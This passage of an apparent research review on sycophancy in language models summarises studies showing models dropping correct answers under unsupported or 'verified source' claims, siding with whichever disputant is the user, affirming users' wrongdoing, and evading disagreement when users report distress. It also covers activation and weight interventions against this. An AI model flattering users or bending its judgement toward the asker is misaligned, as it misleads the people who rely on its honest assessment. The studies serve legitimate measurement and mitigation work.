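Shapira and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on four recent models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They started with difficult multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly. To find a tempting wrong answer, they had another model score the options and picked the highest-scoring wrong one. They then added a sentence endorsing that answer and varied only the sentence's source.

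The user's version was a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is", followed by the option. A neutral third party was called "someone else", "a friend" or "another person". The credible sources included a professor, a standard textbook, several independent sources that agreed, and a lookup tool that the model called.

All of these sources led models to abandon correct answers. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user did so more often than the neutral third party. The four models therefore give the user's unsupported word more weight than someone else's, but they don't treat the user as the highest authority.

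The user's advantage over the third party may be partly reasonable, because the model hears the third party's opinion only through the user, and second-hand evidence is weaker. Suppose a friend is right 70% of the time and the user repeats the friend's answer accurately 95% of the time. By the formula for second-hand reports, the friend's claim then has a weight of 0.75 in log-odds instead of 0.85. That reduction is small, but a user who passes on a friend's answer and still asks the model may also doubt it. "I believe" tells the model that the user agrees with the answer, which "a friend thought" does not. A fair test would have the user endorse the answer in both versions, or in neither.

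The result also cannot show whether friendship matters. Shapira and colleagues grouped the friend with "someone else" and "another person", so the average would hide any advantage for friends over strangers.

Another experiment told models that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed its false answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. This suggests that they take some account of reliability, but a model can rank sources correctly and still give them badly wrong weights. For example, a source that is right 20% of the time on a question with ten options is better than chance, but it gives the model little reason to abandon an answer it is confident in.

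The researchers also compared the lookup tool's output with a user's statement that a tool had returned the same answer. For most models, the user's statement was nearly as persuasive as the tool's output. Users can therefore make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to a credible source, even when the model cannot check the attribution.

### When the user and the source disagree

In their most direct test, Shapira and colleagues had the user and an outside source back different wrong answers in the same prompt. In one version, a university professor gives one answer and the user gives another, starting with "I believe". When a model changed its answer, it usually sided with the more trustworthy source, often by a large margin.

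This finding is strong evidence against the idea that models simply repeat whatever the user believes. But it doesn't show that they put independent evidence above the user's word, because the model has only the user's account of what the professor said. In ordinary use, a person who misremembers or invents a professor's answer could benefit from the model's reliance on that account.

Models might still agree with users to please them. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the model in one condition that the user would read its answer and might reply, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. In both prompts, they told the model that its score depended only on factual accuracy.

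A model could give the same answers in both conditions because it had ignored these instructions. To check for this, the researchers asked it who would receive the answer and had it play a small game for points. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. The best choice was therefore RELAY when the user could see the response and SAFE when only the grader could. In other versions SAFE was always best, so a model could not succeed by choosing RELAY whenever a user was present.

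On factual questions, the user's false claim raised the rate of the wrong answer by a similar amount whether or not the user would see the answer. The models therefore don't seem to give one answer to the user and another to a grader. But the test can't rule out that they learned a habit of agreeing with users because it earned approval during training.

### The pull of a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra found that a credible label can lead models to abandon correct answers. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a short written reply. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", the answer was the wrong one. With the note, seven of the eight models reversed between 45% and 88% of their correct answers.

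They also compared the source with a user on matched questions. The table gives the results for five of the models. The last two columns show the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points, over a prompt with no endorsement.

| Model | Correct answers reversed by the source | Rise in wrong answers: source | Rise in wrong answers: user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
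| Gemma-4 | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 often accepted a false answer from a "verified source" but rarely accepted it from a user, so a test that measured only agreement with users would miss the problem. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both, which shows that a model need not behave this way, although the researchers could interpret only about 77% of its replies. The user's effect was 85% as large as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% in OLMo-3.1. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

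The user in these prompts also claims to be a domain expert, so comparing the user with a verified source can't isolate the effect of being the user.

Other prompts controlled the wording better by quoting an identical sentence from both speakers. The gap between the source and the user then shrank by 42% in all three models, from 34.8 to 20.1 points in Qwen3.5, from 86.5 to 50.0 in GPT-OSS and from 58.8 to 34.0 in OLMo-3.1. The difference in phrasing had evidently inflated the original gap. The same 42% reduction in three separately developed models is surprising, and Kumar and Chopra don't comment on it. Even these prompts describe the source as a verified expert and the user only as "the user", so the two still differ in stated expertise.

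### Removing a direction from the model's activity

A false answer might influence a model through the same internal process whether a source or a user endorses it, or through a separate process for each. Kumar and Chopra investigated this by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. At each stage, several thousand of these numbers together represent the text so far, and one can think of them as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

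The researchers recorded the average point for prompts in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement. The result is a direction in the space, which they call the source direction. They found a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from an activation *h*, they computed

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This is like erasing a place's north–south position on a map while keeping its east–west position. The model then continues processing with the altered numbers.

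In Qwen3.5, removing each direction mainly reduced agreement with the speaker whose prompts it came from. The table shows the percentage-point change in wrong answers.

| Direction removed | When the source endorses the wrong answer | When the user endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona (control) | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The control tests whether models follow sources only because they are playing the role of a helpful assistant. It removes a direction found by comparing the model's default behaviour with role-play, and this had almost no effect in Qwen3.5.

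GPT-OSS also showed a separation. Removing its source direction cut source-endorsed errors by 77.5 points and slightly increased user-endorsed ones. The evidence from OLMo-3.1 is less clear. Removing its user direction affected only user-endorsed errors, but removing its source direction reduced those errors by a similar amount (37.2 points, compared with 33.8). Kumar and Chopra draw no conclusion from OLMo-2 because the control removal also had a large effect. They left Gemma-4 out of this test because the directions they had found did not reliably control its answers.

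Removing a whole direction might disrupt other processing, so the researchers also tried a narrower change. They took the difference between the source and user activations, removed the part that both had in common, and added or subtracted the remainder while the model processed the endorsement, without changing the prompt. Pushing a source's claim toward the user pattern lowered agreement in all three models, closing 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers. Pushing a user's claim toward the source pattern raised agreement. This is good evidence that the models represent some difference between the speakers that affects how far they follow a claim. But the prompts differ in both identity and credentials, so that difference could be "verified expert" versus "no credentials" as easily as "source" versus "user".

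### Removing weights from the model

Shapira and colleagues changed the model's parameters, or weights, instead of its activations. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two much smaller models than those in their behavioural tests. For each model they collected 512 examples in which it gave way to a user's unsupported claim or doubt, then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. If *ℓ* is the loss, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely, the estimated effect of setting a weight *w* to zero is

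change in loss ≈ −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

A large positive value means that removing the weight would make the model less likely to give the sycophantic answer. The researchers made similar estimates for neutral questions and general instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those tasks. They then set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero, out of billions.

This reduced the rate at which Llama deferred to users from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. General abilities stayed close to their original level, including the ability to learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so the models were still using information in the prompt.

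The examples used to choose the weights contained no outside source, but the changed models also responded less to experts, textbooks and tools. The table gives the average shift in log-odds toward the endorsed answer, before and after the removal.

| Model | Endorsed answer | User: before → after | Reliable source: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
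| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

The original shifts show how heavily these models weight an unsupported claim. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds of the user's wrong answer by about 270, which would be appropriate if the user were right about 99% of the time on four-option questions. Qwen's shift of 16.37 multiplies the odds by about 13 million, and no person is reliable enough to justify that. A model's internal scores determine its answers, even though they may not be calibrated beliefs.

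Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources. The new set shared 30% of its weights with the original set in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Even when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, the two sets shared only 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. A set chosen for factual recall shared only about 1%. The overlap between the reliable-source set and the original is therefore far too large to be a by-product of answering factual questions, but many of the selected weights do seem to be specific to one kind of speaker.

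### Can both studies be right?

Shared weights and separable directions sound contradictory, but they fit together if a model's response depends on both a general sensitivity to endorsements and a weight for the particular speaker. As a rough sketch,

shift toward the endorsed answer = *g* × *w*(speaker)

Here *g* is the model's general sensitivity and *w*(speaker) is what the model adds or withholds because of who is talking. Neither team proposed this formula, and real models are certainly more complicated. It predicts that damaging *g* should weaken every speaker's influence by a similar proportion, and the pruning results come close to this. For wrong answers, pruning reduced the user's influence on Llama by 35% and the reliable source's by 40%. In Qwen, it reduced them by 42% and 36%.

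Removing the source direction, by contrast, would mainly change *w*(source). Kumar and Chopra also found signs that the source and user directions share a component. The cosine similarity between them is 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS, where 1 would mean identical directions. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who. They did not test the two parts separately.

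A further experiment supports an overlap between deference to sources and deference to users. The researchers used trivia questions with source endorsements to find a direction in each model's activations, then added that direction during conversations in which a user kept repeating a false assumption. GPT-OSS gave in to the user in 91% of the conversations it had at first handled correctly, up from 39% without the added direction. In Qwen3.5 the rate rose from 45% to 63%. The other three models showed no clear effect.

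The two teams used different models, and Kumar and Chopra's were several times larger, so differences between the models could also explain the apparent contradiction. Applying both methods to a single model would test this. If the sketch is right, pruning should shrink every speaker's effect but leave the speakers' ranking mostly unchanged, while removing a speaker's direction should change the ranking.

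### Resisting the user without rejecting good evidence

Because of the common part, making a model less responsive to users may also make it worse at accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues looked for this trade-off in their four recent models and two smaller ones. For half of the questions, the model had answered correctly and was then given a wrong claim. For the other half, it had answered incorrectly and was then given the right answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the claim.

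| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it accepted at most 54% of the correct answers from credible sources. This follows from its overall acceptance rate of 27%, because correct claims made up half of the total. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem, since its rate of 98% means it accepted at least 96% of the wrong answers from those sources. An ideal model would accept all of the correct claims and none of the wrong ones, for an overall rate of 50%. Measuring how close either model came to that ideal would require separate figures for correct and wrong claims.

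Opus 5 also distinguished less between the two speakers than Sonnet 5 did. Its log-odds of adopting a claim were about 0.3 higher when the claim came from a credible source instead of the user, compared with 2.6 higher for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's low rate of sycophancy therefore seems to come more from a general reluctance to change its answer than from better judgement about whom to believe.

This reluctance could mean that Opus 5 is more confident in its first answers. To keep the model's knowledge constant, Shapira and colleagues applied remedies for sycophancy to each model and measured the change. Some remedies were instructions that mentioned only the user, such as to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, but they also made models less likely to adopt a credible source's answer. The drops for the user and the source were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the recent models and 0.90 for the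 smaller ones.

Instructions can also weaken a model's performance on other tasks. Gently asking Llama not to be overly agreeable cut its rate of giving way to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, a larger drop than pruning achieved. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 57.0% to 35.9%, whereas pruning left that score almost unchanged.

Li, Chu and colleagues had more success with further training. They trained two small models on questions with every combination of right, wrong and conflicting claims from users and documents. After training, Qwen3-8B kept its correct answer in 67% of cases when an outside source contradicted it, up from 18%, but its acceptance of correct claims fell from 92% to 65%. The model did become more discriminating, since its resistance to errors rose far more than its openness to corrections fell. Its accuracy when the user and the document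 disagreed also rose, from 59.9% to 73.7%. The loss of openness was still substantial, because a model that rejects a third of valid corrections would be frustrating to work with.

Kumar and Chopra's method can reduce the influence of sources while leaving that of users mostly unchanged, but it may still involve the trade-off. Removing a related direction from Qwen3.5 cut its agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, with no clear loss on two tests of general ability. However, they built this direction from both correct and incorrect endorsements, and did not check whether the altered model could still learn from a source that was right. The drop could therefore reflect either better judgement or indifference to sources.

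### Approval-seeking or over-weighted evidence?

The recent models' behaviour fits a tendency to give the user's claims too much weight as evidence better than a tendency to please the user. The models side with credible sources against the user, respond to how accurate a source is said to be, and follow the user's false claim about as often when the user will never see the answer. If they mainly tended to please the user, they should side with the user more often against credible sources and follow the false claim less often when the user won't see the answer.

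Some models also give way when the user offers no evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts in which the user only hoped for an answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said", followed by the wrong option. Llama-3.1-8B gave way in 57.7% of these cases, about the same rate as for statements of belief, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for beliefs. Because a wish has no bearing on whether the option is true, this looks much more like accommodation than a response to evidence. The models might also have read "please let it be" as an instruction, or responded to the mere mention of an option. The researchers reported this test only for the two small models, so it is unclear whether the recent ones would do the same.

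Approval-seeking may also explain how models came to give users' claims too much weight. Shapira and colleagues describe how a model handles a claim when it answers, whereas the approval-seeking theory is mostly about what training rewarded. A model could have learned to overvalue users' claims because raters liked agreement, and now do so regardless of its audience. The post-training experiments complicate this explanation because post-training also increased the relative influence of documents, even though a model can't gain approval by agreeing with a document.

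The most relevant result for relationship-based bias is that models follow the user's claims more than a neutral third party's. This shows that a speaker's position in the conversation can change how far a model follows an unsupported claim. But the advantage comes from being the user, and perhaps from speaking first-hand, and it was found on questions with a correct answer that neither person has any special way of knowing.

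## In a dispute between two people, does the model side with the one who is asking?

In the best-controlled experiment so far, two models read both sides of 60 disputes, and on average each strongly favoured whichever side the prompt labelled as the user's. Asking for impartiality didn't remove the bias, and one such request turned it against the user. In most other experiments the model is given only the user's account, so some of its support for the user may be reasonable. These studies vary who the user is but never how close anyone is to the model, and few include a model newer than 2025.

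### Both accounts, with the labels exchanged

Unlike factual questions, personal disputes rarely have a right answer, so Christian and Mazor checked whether a model's verdict stays the same when the user changes sides. They prepared 60 disputes over issues such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and child custody. Each has one set of facts and a first-person account from each party. In one dispute, a person who washes up straight after dinner shares a flat with someone who leaves the dishes to soak overnight.

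Every prompt contains both accounts in full, one headed "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story". The model must then say whose side it would take by answering with one word, "You" or "Them". Either party can be "me" and either account can come first, so each dispute has four versions, making 240 prompts in total. Only the labels and the order differ between versions, so a model that judged by the content would favour the same flatmate in all four.

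Before a model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a score called a logit. The difference between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is in the same units as log-odds. If "You" scores 2 higher than "Them", the model is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely to write "You" as "Them".

Christian and Mazor averaged over the two orders, then compared a model's support for one party when that party was the user with its support for the same party, telling the same story, when the other person was the user. The mean difference was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. As in any swap test, this difference counts the bias twice, once for each party, so being the user adds about 8.05 in Qwen and 4.67 in GPT-4.1. If the model would otherwise favor neither party, the user has a 99.97% chance of winning with Qwen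 and a 99.1% chance with GPT-4.1. In the earlier example, doubling Ana's weight because she was a friend added only 1.39.

Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 was less consistent and leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Its standard error of 1.02 implies a standard deviation of about 8 between disputes, almost as large as the average shift. Christian and Mazor stress that the cases where it leaned against the user don't cancel out the rest, because a person whom the model wrongly blames gains nothing from its favouritism toward someone else.

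The wording of the prompt may inflate the averages. The answer "You" always favours the user, so a model that is simply more likely to output "You" than "Them" would look biased. Asking who is in the wrong would expose this, because "You" would then count against the user. A fixed preference for one word would push every dispute the same way, though, so it can't explain why GPT-4.1 supported the user in most disputes and opposed the user in others. "Side with me" could also read as a request for support instead of a judgement.

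*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the user and a friend bet on opposite answers to a factual question. As a control, it also tests a bet between two of the user's friends. Neither bettor is the user in this version, so any preference the model shows must come from something else, such as the order of the two answers.

### Asking the model to be fair

A user who suspects favouritism can ask for a fair answer. Christian and Mazor tried three such requests. They told the model not to be sycophantic or biased toward the person asking, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user.

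None of these instructions worked reliably. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 every time. GPT-4.1's shift fell to −5.94 when it was told not to be sycophantic, and to between 2.5 and 6.6 under the other instructions. At −5.94, GPT-4.1 would side with the user in about 5% of evenly balanced disputes, whichever party the user was.

The likely reason is that a model can't accurately estimate its own bias. To correct for it by the right amount, the model would have to predict its answer without the labels, and Christian and Mazor's tests on race and gender suggest that it can't. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's race and gender, its answers were 9.24 away from those it gave when that information was left out, compared with 3.85 when they didn't ask. The gap was still 7.25 when they put a redacted version of the case into the same conversation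 and told the model to use only that version.

### A copy that doesn't know who the user is

A model can't forget which party is the user, but a program can start a fresh copy of the same model that never finds out. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", using random letters, and gave the dispute to a fresh copy. They then put the copy's verdict into the original conversation, as the output of a tool the model had called, and measured the model's final answer. The user's chance of winning becomes

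P(model picks user) = P(copy picks user) × P(model agrees) + P(copy picks other) × P(model overrules)

GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. If the copy favoured each side equally often, GPT-4.1 would side with the user 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 53.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% without the copy. Qwen's rates of 94% and 89% give 52.5%. These rough estimates use averages, but they show how much of the bias disappeared. The remaining bias was still statistically significant under all three fairness instructions.

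Christian and Mazor give Qwen's overall rate of agreement as 85%, which can't be an average of 94% and 89% because it is lower than both. GPT-4.1's overall rate of 79% does lie between its two figures. Qwen's overall figure may include prompts with no fairness instruction, since both models agreed with the copy less often in that condition, according to the paper's appendix. If those prompts made up a quarter of the total, Qwen must have agreed in only about 66% of them. The 85% could also be a misprint. Neither explanation would change the difference between favourable and unfavourable verdicts.

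Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, because they saw the copy's impartial verdict and overruled it more often when it went against the user. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that the model just adds the copy's verdict to its own lean toward the user. The two agree when the copy picks the user and conflict when it doesn't, so the model would overrule unfavourable verdicts more often even if it had no intention to flatter.

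Neither model used the remedy well on its own. Qwen almost never consulted a copy in these disputes. GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, but the models often gave the copy too little information to judge the dispute. A developer could instead write the blinded prompt and pass the copy's verdict straight to the user, which would also remove the remaining bias. The copy could still have other biases, such as a preference for whichever account comes first. The copy also needs both accounts, because replacing names with letters achieves little if only one party has told their story.

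### When the user argues back

Sometimes the user's dispute is with the model itself. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether a model accepts an argument more readily when a user presents it as a rebuttal than when it is one of two options to compare. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects. Each answer was then paired with a conflicting answer from another model, along with that other model's reasoning. The original answer was correct in about half of the pairs.

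In one condition, the model received the conflicting reasoning as the user's next message. In the other, it saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer after a rebuttal | Gave it up when comparing side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |
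| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |

Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers less often in the side-by-side comparison, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini gave them up more often, and Kim and Khashabi don't explain why. The comparison also made models less likely to accept valid corrections, with the average rate falling from 66% to 56%. The average rate of giving up correct answers fell further, from 45% to 31%, so the comparison improved judgement slightly overall.

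The user's status may not be the cause, because the rebuttal in this test differed from the comparison mainly in its place in the conversation. It contained no "I think" and only asked the model to assess some reasoning. Casual wording had a much larger effect. "The answer should be C", with no reasons, changed 84.5% of answers on average, while the same bare answer in neutral wording changed 24.1%. The models may have treated "should" as an instruction. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. Someone in a dispute could similarly give both accounts without revealing which is their own.

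### Hearing only one side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often describe only their own side. A model that finds their version plausible isn't necessarily biased, because it has no other information about the quarrel.

Suppose people who are in the right tell a story that makes them look right 95% of the time, and people who are in the wrong do so 70% of the time. A favourable story then adds ln(0.95/0.70), or about 0.31, to the log-odds, which raises the probability that the teller is right from 50% to 58%. If the other party tells their own favourable story in a separate conversation, the probability that they are right is also 58%. Both figures are correct even though they add up to more than 100%, because each rests on different evidence. In either conversation, 58% is too low to justify confident support. A story that makes its own teller look bad is much stronger evidence.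 It changes the log-odds by ln(0.05/0.30), or −1.79, which lowers the probability from 50% to 14%.

*ELEPHANT*, the test of social sycophancy described earlier, includes pairs of prompts that describe the same moral conflict from opposite sides. The 11 models tested tended to affirm whichever side the user took. This could reflect either a strong bias or a slight, justified lean toward the user, because each prompt contains only one person's perspective. A model that gave each user a 58% chance of being right would also side with both if it had to give a verdict.

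Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The readers had also seen only the poster's side, so the missing account from the other person can't explain why the models judged the poster more favorably.

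One poster asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the poster of wrongdoing, praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Nobody disputed the facts, so GPT-4o's reply is closer to leniency than to a bias in whose account it believes.

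The 51% doesn't by itself show favouritism toward the user, because a model that was equally forgiving toward strangers would get the same score. Human readers affirmed none of these posts because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts that readers had condemned.

The study's best-known result is that models affirm users' actions "49% more often" than people do. This figure seems to be an average of percentage-point differences, not a relative increase. On open-ended requests for advice, models affirmed users 48 points more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. Models also affirmed 47% of users who described harmful or dishonest actions. Averaging these two figures with the study's third, 51, gives 48.7. For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the researchers counted only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the action. This left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies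 per model on the advice requests, so many replies took no clear position.

### The same act, by a stranger or by the user

Comparing a model with itself helps separate siding with the user from being lenient towards everyone. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models 200 posts from the same forum twice. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", using five versions of the request and taking the majority verdict. They then sent the post on its own, as a message from a user describing their own behaviour. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply by whether it implied that the person had acted wrongly, and its labels largely agreed with those of three human annotators on a sample.

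The models were much less critical of the user than of the narrator. When replying to the user, the seven models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of their critical verdicts. GPT-5 found the narrator at fault in 143 of the 200 posts, but kept that verdict in only 85 of them when replying to the user.

Changes in the other direction were rare. GPT-5 switched to blaming the user in 3.5% of the posts where it had cleared the narrator, Llama in 4.0%, and Claude in none. These rates are based on very few posts. Claude had cleared only 12 narrators, and Llama's 4.0% is one post out of 25. The main finding doesn't depend on these rates, because random variation alone would be unlikely to make a model withdraw nearly half of its criticisms.

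Both prompts tell the same story, so the missing account of the other party can't explain the change in judgement. But besides changing the narrator's identity, the second prompt leaves out the first's explicit request for an evaluation, so a model might omit its criticism because no one asked for it. A reply that offers the user sympathy but no verdict would count as a change of judgement, even if the model would have given the same verdict when asked.

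*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* describes a comparison that deals with this problem. A model rewrites the post in the third person, keeps every material fact, and ends with the question "Did Person A act wrongly?" Posts on the forum already ask for a verdict, so both versions contain a question about fault. Another model then checks only whether the replies to the two versions assign fault for the act in the same way, so a more sympathetic opening or extra advice doesn't count as a difference.

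As the previous section described, Shapira and colleagues found that on factual questions, models followed the user's false claim about as often when only a grader would see the answer as when the user would. Li, Menon and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because in their second prompt the user both reads the verdict and is the person being judged, and telling someone they behaved badly is different from telling them they chose the wrong option. The finding about factual questions may therefore not extend to personal conflicts.

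### Loneliness, distress and joy

Li, Menon and colleagues also tested whether a user's mood affects the verdict. Before some of the posts, the system instructions described the user as having recently felt angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations might have similar information about a real user.

All seven moods made models drop more of their critical verdicts. Loneliness had the largest effect, raising the share dropped by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress followed at 10.3, and joy had the smallest effect at 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the mood appeared in the system instructions, but its share rose by 16 points when users said they had been feeling distressed.

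Joy also had an effect, which suggests that some of the increase comes from adding any text at all. Li, Menon and colleagues compared each mood description with a prompt that had no added text, and did not test an emotionally neutral description such as the user's hair colour. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding neutral, irrelevant text to posts from the same forum cut the rate at which Qwen3-4B blamed the poster from 48.5% to 22.1%. GPT-4.1's rate hardly changed, from 6.1% to 5.7%, so this effect may be mostly confined to small models. If the effect of joy is entirely due to the extra text, loneliness itself accounts for only about 5 points of the 12.9-point increase seen with it.

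Moods also made models avoid taking a position. In a second test, with 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, Li, Menon and colleagues looked at opinions that a model rejected when it judged them independently. Without any mood, models often partly accepted these opinions when they replied to the user. With a negative mood, they more often gave no view. Anger raised GPT-4o's evasion rate by 63 points. A user who gets such a reply may not realise that the model would have disagreed if someone else had held the opinion.

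The researchers scored the judgement separately from the politeness and empathy of the reply, because a gentler tone toward a distressed person is usually appropriate. A person's loneliness is a reason for the model to be kind when it tells them they treated their sister unfairly, but it doesn't make the treatment fairer.

### What the advice does to the quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how a model's side-taking affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers set the model either to affirm users' actions or not to, and the affirming version did so about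 as often as leading commercial systems do.

The table shows how the two groups' answers differed on a seven-point scale, relative to the group that received no affirmation.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
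| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received no affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received it. The affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

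Participants didn't seem to discount the advice as partisan. Some described models that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair". Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to want to use the same adviser again, so developers who train models on users' ratings could reward side-taking without intending to. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as written by an AI significantly changed participants' judgements about the conflict, although people trusted the AI less.

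In an earlier version of the study, released under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people and estimated the extra affirmation at 50%. The published version adds the experiment on human and AI labels, and its results closely match the earlier ones.

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral adviser. The differences could therefore come from affirmation making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues looked for a neutral reply but found that readers often took apparently neutral ones as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so a disapproving adviser may have pushed some participants toward apologies they didn't owe. The study also measured intentions right after the conversation, and people may not have acted on them.

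### Newer models

Most of these results come from old models. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from early 2025, and several generations of models have followed each. The newest models in Li, Menon and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in the second half of 2025. No published experiment seems to have repeated Christian and Mazor's design, which presents both accounts and swaps the labels, on a model released in 2026.

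*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) comes closest in the models it covers, testing 13, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 38 topics. Claude Opus 4.6 plays users with different views in five-turn conversations. Another model then judges whether the tested model's final reply agrees with a fixed claim, rejects it, stays neutral or refuses to discuss it. A verdict that changes with the user's side suggests sycophancy, but the simulated users also make different arguments, which could have changed the tested model's answer. The topics are general claims in areas such as values, philosophy and scientific consensus, not conflicts between two people.

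Wang and Koch found that GPT-5.4 adopted the user's position on moral dilemmas far less often than GPT-4o did, which gives some reason to expect newer models to take sides less often. However, the dilemmas in their prompts were other people's, so agreeing with the user never meant clearing the user of blame.

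## Do models excuse wrongdoing by friends and family?

Models recommend reporting a crime somewhat less often when the culprit is the witness's friend or relative, but they still recommend it in most cases. They predict that ordinary people would be far more lenient. In a separate study of moral dilemmas, family ties seemed to influence most models less than they influenced people. Both studies used relationships described in short scenarios, so neither shows whether a model would cover for someone it had interacted with.

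### How people treat a culprit they know

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 people to imagine witnessing seven offences, from the theft of $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. For each offence, participants rated from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely) how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close relative. In two further experiments, 142 and 151 people answered the same questions after a short writing task.

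| Culprit | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.32 | 5.42 | 5.23 |
| Acquaintance | 5.02 | 5.16 | 4.89 |
| Close friend | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.09 |
| Close relative | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.74 |

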